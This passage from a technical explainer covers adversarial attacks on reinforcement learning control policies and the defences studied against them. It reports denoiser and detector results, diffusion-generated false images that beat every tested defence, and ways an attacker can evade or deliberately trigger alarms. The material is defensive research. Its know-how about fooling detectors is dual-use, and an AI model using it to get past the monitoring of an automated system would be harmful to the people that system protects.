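Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on five simulated robots. For each, they defended one policy trained with TD3 and one with PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The perturbation budget was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other three. The attacker didn't know about the defence. For each attack, the table gives the reward without the defence, then with it. The "No attack" column gives the reward with the defence.

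| Robot and policy | No attack | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 390 / 2,219 | 960 / 3,328 | 267 / 2,814 | 1,629 / 3,287 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 271 / 2,615 | 700 / 3,569 | 247 / 3,068 | 217 / 2,751 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 751 / 4,005 | 478 / 4,329 | 187 / 4,772 | 762 / 4,538 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | 241 / 1,785 | 3,510 / 4,737 | −38 / 1,393 | 1,582 / 1,741 |
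| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 | 1,770 / 8,946 | 1,603 / 8,471 | 1,017 / 8,174 | 1,802 / 8,838 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 | 1,072 / 6,115 | 1,665 / 4,218 | 833 / 3,765 | 274 / 4,477 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | 603 / 3,516 | −46 / 2,137 | −893 / 2,809 | 522 / 4,729 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | −351 / 5,404 | −157 / 1,042 | 558 / 4,574 | 196 / 5,497 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 431 / 4,849 | 454 / 4,042 | 585 / 5,130 | 420 / 5,125 |
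| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 531 / 3,161 | 406 / 3,508 | 415 / 3,630 | 396 / 1,695 |

On average, the defence raised the reward under attack from 12% to 84% of the clean level for the TD3 policies, and from 14% to 72% for the PPO policies. It did worst on Ant with PPO under the Q-function attack, where the agent kept only 19% of its clean reward. It did no worse overall against the two attacks left out of training.

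False alarms reduce reward only slightly in this design, because the denoiser's output is usually close to the true observation. Without an attack, the defended policies still earned 91% to 100% of their original reward. The least accurate detector was right on 95% of clean steps, so it could raise about 50 false alarms in 1,000 clean steps, which is too many to use it for triggering a shutdown.

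Xiong and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows both networks. The agent's reward ranged from 28% lower to 63% higher than under the original attacks, and it was higher in over half of the 40 combinations. This attacker could always have used the original attack, so the search for a better one must often have failed. The attack may also contain an error. In the main text, the attacker keeps the detector's reconstruction close to the observation to avoid an alarm. In the appendix's formulas, the attacker instead pushes the reconstruction away from the true observation, which does not help avoid an alarm.

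### False images with no noise to remove

A denoiser can restore an observation only if the altered version still contains information about the true state. An attack with a budget of 0.15, for example, keeps each number within 0.15 of its true value. In a replay or a perfect illusory attack, later observations may be unrelated to the current state, in which case a denoiser can't restore them.

Sun, Liu and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that newer denoisers also succeeded mainly because the attacks made only small changes to pixel values. Such changes add visible noise but rarely change what an image shows. Their own attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic images that are consistent with what the agent has already seen. For example, it can remove a pedestrian from a car's camera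 image, or make it look as if the car has already passed the crossing.

The attacker knows the policy, the defences and the true state. Sun and colleagues report that the attack broke every defence they tested, including diffusion-based denoisers, and cut the agents' reward by more than 50% in various environments. Xiong and colleagues' results therefore support cleaning as a response to small perturbations, but not to false images of this kind.

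### What to tolerate and what to detect

Against small perturbations, a defender may not need an alarm at all. The comparison by Franzmeyer and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows where this stops working. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the improvement from randomised smoothing from 61% to 15%, and the improvement from training against an attacker (adversarial pre-training) from 10% to 8%. (One passage gives the smaller budget as 0.02, but the appendix uses 0.05 throughout, so 0.02 is probably a slip.)

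Three of these four figures match the appendix if they are percentage points on a damage scale from 0 to 100. Against the state-adversarial attack, adversarial pre-training reduced the damage from 85 to 75 with the smaller budget and from 87 to 79 with the larger one. Smoothing reduced it from 87 to 72 with the larger budget. Under either defense, an attacker with the larger budget could therefore still do more than 70% of the maximum damage.

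The detector, by contrast, missed far fewer state-adversarial attacks when the attacker had the larger budget. A defender can therefore use a robust policy against small perturbations and an alarm for large ones. A large illusory attack gets past both, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also call for protecting the hardware. They acknowledge that real systems may have no safe way to respond to an alarm.

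More recent methods make policies more robust without an alarm. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, round every number in the observation to the nearest of a few learned values, which removes most small changes. They chose rounding partly because an attacker can also target a neural denoiser. In the Atari game Freeway, an attack limited to changes of 5 out of 255 brightness levels reduced an ordinary agent's score from 33.9 to 0, and the score of an agent with rounding from 33.5 to 28.1. With too few values, the agent performs worse even without an attack.

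Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, train a policy to account for every true state near the observation, giving more weight to states from which an attacker would have good reason to report that observation. On HalfCheetah, a strong learned attack reduced an ordinary policy's reward from 5,794 to −388, and their policy's from 5,538 to 4,478. Without an attack, their policy earned about 4% less reward than the ordinary one. The method also assumes that the true state is close to the reported one.

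### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

The cheaper the response, the lower the defender can set the alarm threshold. Suppose an attacker is active in one episode in 1,000 (p = 0.001), and an attack that meets no response does D = 1,000 units of damage. A response costs F whenever the alarm goes off and prevents a share e of the damage if there is an attack. With a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β per episode, the expected cost of an episode is

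F[(1 − p)α + p(1 − β)] + pD[1 − e(1 − β)].

Suppose also that the detector adds up 900 readings from the sensor with a bias of 0.1, and that a response at that point is still in time. The total, in standard deviations, averages 0 in clean operation and 3 under attack. The cheapest threshold is then

h = 1.5 + ⅓ ln [(1 − p)F / (p(eD − F))].

The values of F and e below are invented for illustration.

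| Response | F | e | Threshold h | False alarms | Misses | Cost per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Clean the readings | 0.1 | 50% | 0.96 | 17% | 2% | 527 |
| Cautious controller | 5 | 90% | 2.07 | 1.9% | 18% | 359 |
| Stop | 100 | 100% | 3.07 | 0.11% | 53% | 682 |

Stopping the system prevents all the damage when the alarm is right, but false alarms do so much harm that the defender has to accept missing half the attacks. Stopping at the cautious controller's threshold would bring the cost to about 2,170, more than twice the cost with no detector.

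Even at the best threshold for the cautious controller, only about one alarm in 24 is real. If a person is also called to check each alarm, they will find nothing wrong about 23 times out of 24.

The result depends heavily on p, which a defender can rarely estimate well. If attacks are ten times rarer, each threshold rises by about 0.77, and the stopping rule misses 80% of attacks instead of 53%. The calculation also assumes a fixed attack, so a defender should repeat it with the most damaging attack found at each threshold.

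### Alarms the attacker wants

An attacker who can alter a sensor can also deliberately set off the alarm by sending one absurd reading, which requires neither stealth nor a model of the system. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because the attacker can send a larger error. The alarm is correct, since there is an attack, but the harm comes from the response to it.

At the figures above, if an attacker provokes ten alarms per 1,000 episodes, stopping the system each time would add 1,000 units, as much as the original attack adds with no defence. Switching to the cautious controller would add 50 units, and cleaning would add 1. An attacker might also provoke an alarm to switch the system to a fallback controller that is easier to deceive. Repeated alarms could also lead operators to ignore the detector before the main attack begins.

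The defender can make provoked alarms less useful to the attacker by matching the response to the evidence. The system can discard a single absurd reading and use a prediction for a few steps. If the readings stay suspicious, it can switch to the cautious controller. It can wait to stop until a sensor the attacker can't alter, such as the pole's second angle sensor described earlier, confirms that the plant is in danger.
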